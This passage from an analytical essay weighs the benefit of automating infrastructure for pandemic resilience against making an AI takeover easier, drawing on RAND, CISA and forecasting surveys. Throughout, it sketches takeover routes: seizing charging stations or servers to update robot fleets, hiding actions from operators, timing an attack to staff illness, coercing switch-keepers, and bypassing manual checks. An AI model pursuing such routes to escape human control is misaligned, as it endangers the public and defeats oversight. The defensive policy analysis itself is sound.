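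*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that a single software update could make millions of robots work for an adversary, such as a hostile state or an AI that has escaped human control. The paper borrows the cybersecurity rule of least functionality, under which a machine should have only the functions its task needs and anyone who wants to add another should have to justify it. For example, a robot that only inspects pipes doesn't need hands or a processor that could run a large AI model.

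The table lists their main proposals, with a judgement of how each might fail. "General AI" here means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

| Proposal | What it would prevent | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Include only necessary functions and prefer specialised machines | A hijacked machine doing other work | Varied repairs may need general-purpose robots |
| Keep general AI out of robot controllers | A robot improvising harmful plans | A general AI elsewhere could send it instructions |
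| Require human approval before general AI writes or downloads a controller | An AI reprogramming robots by itself | People may approve code they don't understand |
| Update software only by wire, at authorised charging stations | A wireless message hijacking robots at work | An AI could take over the charging stations |
| Give authorised people a secure control channel | Outsiders steering the robots | Attackers can steal passwords |
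| Build in safe shutdown | A faulty or hijacked robot carrying on | A utility may have nobody to do the robot's work |

Even with the ban on general AI in controllers, Vermeer and colleagues would let a general AI help design a narrower system that only steers the robot and does its task. A utility could then have a capable robot without putting a general AI inside it.

A rule that robots can only be updated by wire protects less if their charging stations get the software from one central server. The prototype humanoids that Lee described run for an hour or two on a battery, so an AI that controlled the server could update a whole fleet within hours. The rule would work much better if a person had to carry each update to the station.

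Most of these measures protect against an AI that seizes machines while people are still around to respond. They would do less to stop an AI that had already killed everyone, since it could spend years replacing the controllers if it had a few robots with hands. Without such robots, it would face a much harder problem than a missing password. Least functionality is therefore probably the most valuable of these measures for keeping AI dependent on human labour.

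Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans on capable robots would work. People would have to agree that a ban was worth the economic loss, and in most settings they may decide it isn't. Some manufacturers would ignore the rules, while others would follow the wording but defeat the purpose. Inspectors might also struggle to check so many machines.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) find in *Embodied AI* that current rules for industrial robots and driverless cars don't suit machines that act with great autonomy and keep learning. They recommend compulsory testing and certification, but a robot that keeps learning may behave differently a year after it passes.

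A pandemic programme could avoid part of this problem, because a government that pays for the machines can refuse to buy ones that break its rules. Its refusal would not affect the robots that everyone else buys.

### How much should software decide?

Software that controls a power grid or waterworks also needs limits, even if no robots are involved. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* for bounded autonomy, in which what an AI may do alone depends on the task and the consequences of a mistake.

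Under their scheme, software could act alone on tasks people are too slow for, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds. In normal operation, it would run the equipment while a supervisor watched and could take over. After a failure, it would need a person's approval before restoring service. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits, because AI does badly in situations unlike those in its training data.

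A pandemic makes human control difficult because it is a crisis with few people available. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that people also judge badly under stress, and that a stream of alerts can overwhelm an operator. Suppose software sends 60 approval requests an hour and each takes two minutes to check, which is work for two people. If one were ill, the other would have to approve half the requests unchecked, and human control would be mostly nominal.

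Sharma and Pursiainen suggest designing systems to show operators only the most relevant information. This would help if the AI were honest, but a hostile AI that chose what operators saw could hide what it was doing. Designers might do better to reduce the number of decisions, or to use simple equipment that doesn't need AI.

The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners in several other countries. It advises operators to check whether an established technology would do before they choose AI, to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Many pumping stations may need only traditional control logic in a pandemic, since it can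 follow fixed rules with few staff and no general AI.

### What happened in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) describes how the intruders operated the companies' circuit breakers remotely, probably with stolen passwords. They then wiped computers and disabled equipment at substations, apparently to slow the recovery. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

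The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. Their control systems took much longer to recover, and all three were still running under constraints when American investigators reported in February. If nobody had known how to work the network by hand, customers might have had to wait for at least some of those repairs.

Automation had also helped the attackers. Industrial security specialists wrote in E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) that the companies were particularly interesting targets because operators could open breakers remotely at many substations. An AI without robots could have used the same controls but could not have stopped a technician from closing a breaker by hand.

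A 2019 press release from Senator Jim Risch's office, *Risch, King Reintroduce Bill to Protect Energy Infrastructure from Cyberattacks*, said the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology. Risch and Senator Angus King wanted to study replacing some automated systems with manual procedures, so that an attacker would have to touch the equipment. Utility Dive reported that the Senate passed their bill that June as part of the annual defence bill, with a two-year pilot programme.

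The Ukraine outage is still fairly weak evidence about a long emergency. E-ISAC and SANS rate its effect on the national power system as low because it was short and affected a small share of customers. The staff also weren't working through a pandemic.

A study by the US energy regulator, FERC (2017), suggests that manual recovery could work on larger networks. It examined how eight American grid organisations would restore power if they lost their computerised control systems during a blackout. All eight could do it, but it would take longer and require sending staff out to monitor and switch equipment. FERC sought volunteers with a good reputation and experience of disasters, and it relied on documents, discussions and site visits, so an average utility might do worse in a real blackout.

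### Would anyone be well enough to take over?

Manual operation needs more people in more places, which is what a pandemic planner is trying to avoid. Suppose a utility needs 300 people to run its network by hand, and illness and fear might keep 40% of trained staff away. It would have to train 500. If each of them practised for ten days a year, the practice would take 5,000 working days, or about as much labour as 22 full-time jobs. (The headcounts are invented.)

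Without practice, people in the reserve might be unable to do the work. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Vermeer and colleagues similarly worry that after a large attack, there might be too few trained people to repair infrastructure because robots had been doing the work. Retired technicians could fill some gaps for a few years, but a utility that had automated a job for a generation would have none to call on.

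Nobody seems to have studied dedicated reserve crews for a pandemic. They look feasible for small, critical teams, which a utility could house on site and supply with its best respirators. FERC already advises grid organisations to plan food, shelter and transport for the extra staff that manual restoration requires, and to practise restoring power without their usual controls.

A hostile AI could wait until the most technicians were ill before seizing the controls. Planners therefore can't assume that an outbreak and an attack on the controls are unrelated and very unlikely to coincide.

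Measures against the two dangers can also conflict. ASD's ACSC (2026) advises infrastructure operators to prepare to disconnect vital control systems from all other networks during a cyberattack, and to plan to keep them disconnected for an extended period. The first step in its example plan for an electricity company is to cut off remote workers, who might be the company's only operators during a pandemic.

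Operators could live on site, in separate rooms wired directly to the isolated control network, so that they could keep working after the company cut its outside connections. This would cost more than letting people log in from home, and a utility would have to build the rooms beforehand.

CISA's CI Fortify programme gives American operators similar advice. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it asks them to prepare to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". Many pandemic plans cover about the same length of time. But Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that the programme isn't binding regulation, and some utilities will probably decide that they can't afford to follow it.

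### Machines kept for emergencies

A utility could also buy automation and leave it switched off until a pandemic begins. People would keep doing the work in normal times, so they would keep their skills, and an AI would still need them. This idea seems to have had little study, so the arguments below are inferences.

Standby machines would protect best against a sudden attack. If a person had to fit a missing part before each machine could run, many would never start after an attack that killed everyone within days. In a slower pandemic, people would switch them on as their colleagues fell ill, which could leave an AI with working machines. An AI could cause such a pandemic so that people would start the machines.

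The machines would also be expensive for the work they did. A $100,000 robot stored for years and used only in one three-month emergency would cost about $1,100 per day of use, while an elastomeric respirator costs less than a dollar a day. Idle equipment can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed, so staff would have to test it regularly.

Once owners had paid for the machines, they would be tempted to use them every day to save wages, and the standby plan could turn into ordinary automation within a few years. A government might also switch them on to break a strike. Requiring the utility, the regulator and the workers' union to agree before anyone fitted the missing parts would make both uses less likely, though it could cause delays in a real emergency.

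Standby automation therefore seems best suited to cheap, simple machines, such as extra remote controls for valves. General-purpose robots are a poor fit because they are expensive to leave idle and would be the most useful to an AI.

### Could people preserve AI's reliance on them?

Leaving machines idle is one way to deliberately keep AI dependent on people. Coefficient Giving raises this general idea in a list of unanswered questions about robotics, asking whether people can strengthen AI systems' reliance on them. (The published text has "reliability", which appears to be a slip.) Coefficient Giving also asks whether regulation, logistics or supply chains could delay the use of robots in important parts of the stack, such as chip making, even after the technology is ready.

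Chip making looks like a good place to start preserving human labour, since it matters far more to an AI than to a pandemic planner. A government could subsidise automatic controls for waterworks but not robots for chip plants, while barely weakening its pandemic plan. This might have little effect, though, because chip makers would probably automate without a subsidy.

Electricity is harder to withhold from AI, because households need it too. A country could automate the grid but require someone to reset a switch by hand each week at every large AI data centre to keep its power on. If everyone died, homes and pumps might keep their power while the data centres lost theirs. None of the researchers discussed here has proposed this, and an AI could get around it by using one robot with hands to reset or bypass the switch, or by moving its work to a country without the rule.

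A switch like this would also depend on very few people. If 500 data centres each had four people who could reset the switch, an AI would need the help of at most 2,000 workers, and only one at each site. Cotra thinks an AI could coerce or win over a group of about that size. Preserving a large and varied workforce would be safer but cost more.

The cost might still be affordable. Keeping 20,000 people in jobs that machines could do, at $100,000 each, would cost $2 billion a year. A respirator stockpile for vital workers would cost about as much, but only once. The harder problem is that individual companies would pay while everyone benefited. Perlo and colleagues expect robots to make employers less reliant on workers and less responsive to their needs, so employers would gain by evading a rule to keep these workers. Countries might do the same if they thought their rivals were automating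 faster.

Even a rule that kept infrastructure dependent on human technicians might not prevent a takeover, since an AI could threaten the technicians it needed. The technicians would also have to do the work regularly, because people who only watched machines would gradually lose the skills that made them hard to replace.

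## How should pandemic risk and AI risk be weighed here?

Even if a government limits its robots and trains reserve crews, automating its waterworks could still make an AI takeover slightly easier. Whether it should accept that depends on how likely an extreme pandemic and a takeover attempt are, and on how much the automation would change the outcome of each. Researchers have published estimates of both risks, although none measures quite what a planner needs. Nobody seems to have estimated how much the automation would change either outcome.

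### How likely is each risk?

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who proposed the respirator stockpile, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that there is a 1–3% chance of a biological catastrophe causing human extinction in our lifetimes. This is one specialist's judgement, and people who think a risk is large are more likely to choose a career preventing it.

Researchers have surveyed larger groups about much smaller outbreaks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

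The institute then found that an OpenAI model had already matched such a team, which most respondents had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, this means the estimate should have been 1.5% all along. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people some months later, the median was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). It fell to 0.2% once respondents learned that AI had not clearly helped novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Before they learned this, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

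The most recent large survey on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

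An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, gathered predictions from 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Half of those asked directly about the risk gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
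| Snyder-Beattie, August 2025 | Human extinction from a biological catastrophe | Our lifetimes | 1–3% |
| 46 biosecurity and biology experts, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 0.3%, or 1.5% with very capable AI |
| 65 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, after the trial | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 only | 0.2% |
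| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power caused by AI | None stated | 5% or more, according to half |

### Why the estimates don't compare directly

Dividing one row of this table by another would be meaningless, mainly because the outcomes differ so much in size. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four pandemics in the past 100 years that killed the equivalent of a million people in today's population. That suggests a 4% chance each year and a 33.5% chance over ten years, before any adjustment for better medicine or more travel. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 800 times as many people.

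Estimates of AI risk depend just as much on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, defined as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe intangible harm. The institute's experts gave only a 1% chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress.

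The categories also overlap. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the resulting deaths could count towards both risks. The institute's median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid AI progress, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Some respondents said they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. Subtracting AI's share, about 10%, from the 15% would therefore not give the risk from pandemics.

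None of these estimates is for an extreme pandemic, which might cause industry to collapse while leaving most people alive. The chance of one is presumably between Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% for extinction and the Center for Global Development's estimate of about 50% within 25 years for another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19. "AI-related catastrophe" is an equally poor match for AI takeover, because it would exclude a takeover that killed few people and might include a war that started because of a faulty AI.

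A 2022 forecasting tournament came closer to a fair comparison, because the same people considered several risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both superforecasters and experts thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Their answers predate most of the AI progress described above, so they are better evidence for the ranking than for any particular ratio between the risks.

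### A break-even calculation

A planner can still ask how large the side effect on AI risk would have to be before it outweighed the protection. Over some fixed period, let

- *p* be the chance of an extreme pandemic;
- *r* be the amount by which the programme cuts the chance that such a pandemic causes collapse;
- *q* be the chance that an AI attempts a takeover;
- *k* be the share of attempts that AI's dependence on human labour would stop;
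- *m* be the share of that dependence the programme removes, beyond what business would remove anyway.

The programme prevents a collapse with probability *p* × *r* and allows a takeover with probability *q* × *k* × *m*. If the two outcomes are equally bad, it breaks even when

*m* = (*p* × *r*) / (*q* × *k*).

Suppose *p* is 1%, *r* is 10 percentage points, and *q* and *k* are both 10%. These values are invented. The benefit is then a 0.1% chance of preventing a collapse, and the programme breaks even when *m* is 10%.

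| *m* | Collapse prevented | Takeover allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | The benefit is ten times the cost |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Break-even |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% | The cost is twice the benefit |

If an AI takeover killed about half of all people, as Greenblatt guesses it would, it might be no worse for people alive today than a collapse that led to mass starvation. A takeover looks much worse to someone who cares mainly about the distant future, because people could rebuild after a collapse but might never regain control from an AI.

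*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives two estimates of how much of humanity's long-term potential a worldwide loss of industry would destroy. Audience members polled at an effective altruism conference gave an average of 16%, and Sandberg's own estimate averaged 7%. By these estimates, a takeover that destroyed all of that potential would be about 6 or 14 times as bad as a collapse, and the break-even *m* would fall from 10% to 1.6% or 0.7%.

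Cheaper protection would also reduce the benefit of automation. If every vital worker already had a respirator, which costs far less than a robot, automation might cut the chance of collapse by one percentage point instead of ten, and the break-even *m* would then be 1%. A planner should therefore estimate *r* assuming the cheap measures are in place, or at least acknowledge that they aren't.

The formula leaves out several other effects. An AI that needed fewer workers might be more willing to attack, which would raise *q*. People might also use AI to seize power. The institute's median expert gives about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040.

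The same experts also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A water utility that put AI in charge of its pumps would add to that risk even if no AI ever attempted a takeover.

### How much would a programme add to what business does anyway?

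If a government began a pandemic programme now, *m* would probably be a few per cent at most. The programme would barely affect chip making or mining, and an AI would still need millions of people. Many of the machines would also have arrived without public money, since factories already install hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year.

Commercial automation reduces the programme's benefit as well as its danger. If companies would have installed nine tenths of the same machines by themselves, the programme adds only a tenth of the protection and a tenth of the danger, so the balance between them stays the same. The argument that companies will automate anyway therefore suggests that the programme matters little, but not that it does more good than harm.

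There is more reason to subsidise pandemic-resilient automation if companies would otherwise automate the work AI needs but neglect the work people need in a pandemic. This seems plausible in some cases. AI companies can afford to automate data centres, while a small-town waterworks may have no money for remote controls. But a subsidy could also pay to automate work AI needs that companies find unprofitable to automate themselves, such as repairing power lines in remote areas. These may be some of the last jobs that keep an AI dependent on people.

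Public orders could also raise *m* indirectly by helping robot makers expand. This effect would be larger if governments bought early, when robot makers had few other customers. However, less of a safeguard would be at stake if the robots could not yet do varied repairs.

Because *m* depends so much on the type of machine, it makes more sense to estimate it for each project than for "automation" as a whole. The table keeps *p* at 1% and *q* and *k* at 10%, and uses invented values of *r* and *m* for four projects. The values of *r* and *m* include only what each project adds to commercial automation.

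| Project | *r* | *m* | Collapse prevented | Takeover allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised machines in food plants | 3% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Remote operation of water and power | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Automatic grid control | 5% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| General-purpose repair robots, once AI needs only a few thousand people | 5% | 20% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The order of the rows is easier to defend than their values, because it follows from how much each kind of machine would help an AI manage without people.

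### How timing changes the answer

A pandemic could start this year, but an AI takeover probably needs more capable AI than exists today. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an extreme pandemic is 1% in each of the next two decades, while the chance of a takeover attempt is 1% in the first and 19% in the second. With *r* and *k* at 10%, the break-even *m* is 100% in the first decade and about 5% in the second. Almost any programme would be worthwhile if its effects ended after ten years, but machines installed in the first decade may still be running in the second.

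This favours equipment that is quick to install and easy to remove, and it makes forecasts of AI progress important. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If the panel does agree, the median date for that agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. On that timeline, a machine that lasted 15 years would do much of its work before the danger was greatest. If Cotra is right that self-sufficient AI will probably arrive within ten years, a programme that took ten years to build might finish just as human labour mattered most.

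Forecasters have tended to expect AI progress too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about physical work. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, Parry and colleagues' median respondent expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks, and only 5% did. AI takeover may therefore depend both on AI's reasoning, which people underestimate, and on its ability to help with physical work, which they overestimate.

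### Do the two risks rise together?

Faster AI progress seems to raise both risks. In the institute's surveys, the estimated chance of a human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with very capable AI, and the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 2% to 10% with rapid progress. If *p* and *q* both rose fivefold like this, the break-even *m* would stay the same, although the programme's benefit and harm would both be five times as large.

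*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), by contrast, rejects the idea that people should hurry to build superintelligence because it could protect them from plagues. AI would first speed up biology in general, which would also bring the knowledge needed to make an extinction-level pathogen sooner. If AI packed a century of progress into ten years, that knowledge might arrive by 2036, even if every AI refused to help with weapons.

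According to the essay, the biological danger would end only when AI was powerful enough to control what everyone did with biology. Biological risk would therefore be lowest if AI became that powerful soon after it began to speed up research. But people would then have little time to make the AI safe, so takeover risk would be highest. Slow progress would give them more time to make it safe, but would also give someone more time to make the pathogen.

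If this is right, pandemic automation is both more valuable and less dangerous when progress is slow. Suppose *p* is 2% and *q* is 5% if progress is slow, and *p* is 0.5% and *q* is 20% if it is fast. With *r* and *k* still at 10%, the break-even *m* would be 40% in the slow case and 2.5% in the fast one.

One reader objected that the argument assumes AI will speed up dangerous research but not the work of managing it. The reader compared this work to computer security, where developers with a short head start can use a powerful model to fix flaws before attackers find them. The comparison is limited, because nobody can update people's immune systems overnight. Another reader pointed out that people can steer AI towards detecting pathogens as well as decide how fast to develop it. Respirators and clean air would also lower biological risk without giving an AI control of anything, so low biological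 risk doesn't have to come with high takeover risk.

### What published comparisons find

Snyder-Beattie chose to work on biological risk even though AI may be the larger danger. If AI had a 30% chance of causing extinction, a figure Snyder-Beattie used only as an example, it would be at least ten times as likely as biology to do so. But fewer than 100 people work full-time on the worst biological catastrophes, and Snyder-Beattie considers the problem very solvable, so one more person might still achieve more there than in AI.

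Denkenberger and colleagues tried to calculate this kind of trade-off by comparing AI safety research with preparation for a worldwide loss of industry, which a solar storm, a cyberattack, nuclear weapons or an extreme pandemic might cause. They ran two versions of a Monte Carlo model, one drawing partly on the conference poll and the other using Sandberg's estimates.

| Money spent on preparing for loss of industry | Chance that it does more good than AI safety spending: poll version | Sandberg's version |
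|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | Over 99% | 99% |
| The last dollar of a programme costing roughly $30–50 million | 88% | 50% |

The next dollar spent on preparation does so well mostly because so little had already been spent. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Preparation had received under $100,000, so the next dollar was worth about 300 times as much as the 30 millionth. For AI safety, they assumed spending of $3 billion. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, that AI safety was more important overall and deserved more money in total.

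These percentages warrant caution. Denkenberger works for ALLFED, which researches this kind of preparation, and the conference audience had just heard a presentation on the subject. The study dates from 2021, so its AI figures don't reflect how fast AI has advanced since.

More importantly, the preparation they priced consists of shortwave radios, plans for moving people to food, and instructions for making hand tools and converting cars to be pulled by animals. None of this involves automation or would help an AI run without people, so the preparation's *m* is close to zero.

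Some kinds of resilience might protect people from pandemics and also strengthen human labour as a check on AI. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately cut off electricity around the world to stop a rogue AI. Workers would find this easier if their families could still get food and clean water. The researchers don't include this benefit in their model, and nobody seems to have tested whether such plans would work.

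### Are such estimates worth using?

Some critics would reject the whole calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe estimates of this risk as speculation put through "pseudo-quantification". The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that past deaths from AI would be almost no guide to the technology people fear, because it doesn't exist yet.

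Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its questions, and reported critics' concern that speculation about extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether people with particular views had been more likely to take part and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but this doesn't address the objection to the wording.

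A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right either. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-term questions had much the same range of views on long-term risks as people who did badly. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

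*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting company Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities because they let people check later who was right. This is a good argument for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, but a much weaker one for forecasts of a takeover that might happen decades from now or leave nobody free to check the forecasts.

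Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests keeping ignorance separate from chance. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence for that figure, or almost no evidence either way. Lohn would therefore also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that it won't. For pandemic automation, the evidence is probably weak on both sides.

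A planner with weak evidence can instead calculate how likely a takeover attempt would have to be before a project did more harm than good. With the invented values in the project table, this threshold is 50% for remote operation, 10% for automatic grid control and 2.5% for the repair robots. The food machines would be worthwhile even if an attempt were certain.

The worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are estimates for catastrophes. Attempts would be more common than catastrophes because some would fail. If the groups' estimates for attempts were only slightly higher, both could support the food machines and remote operation, but they would disagree about grid control and the robots.
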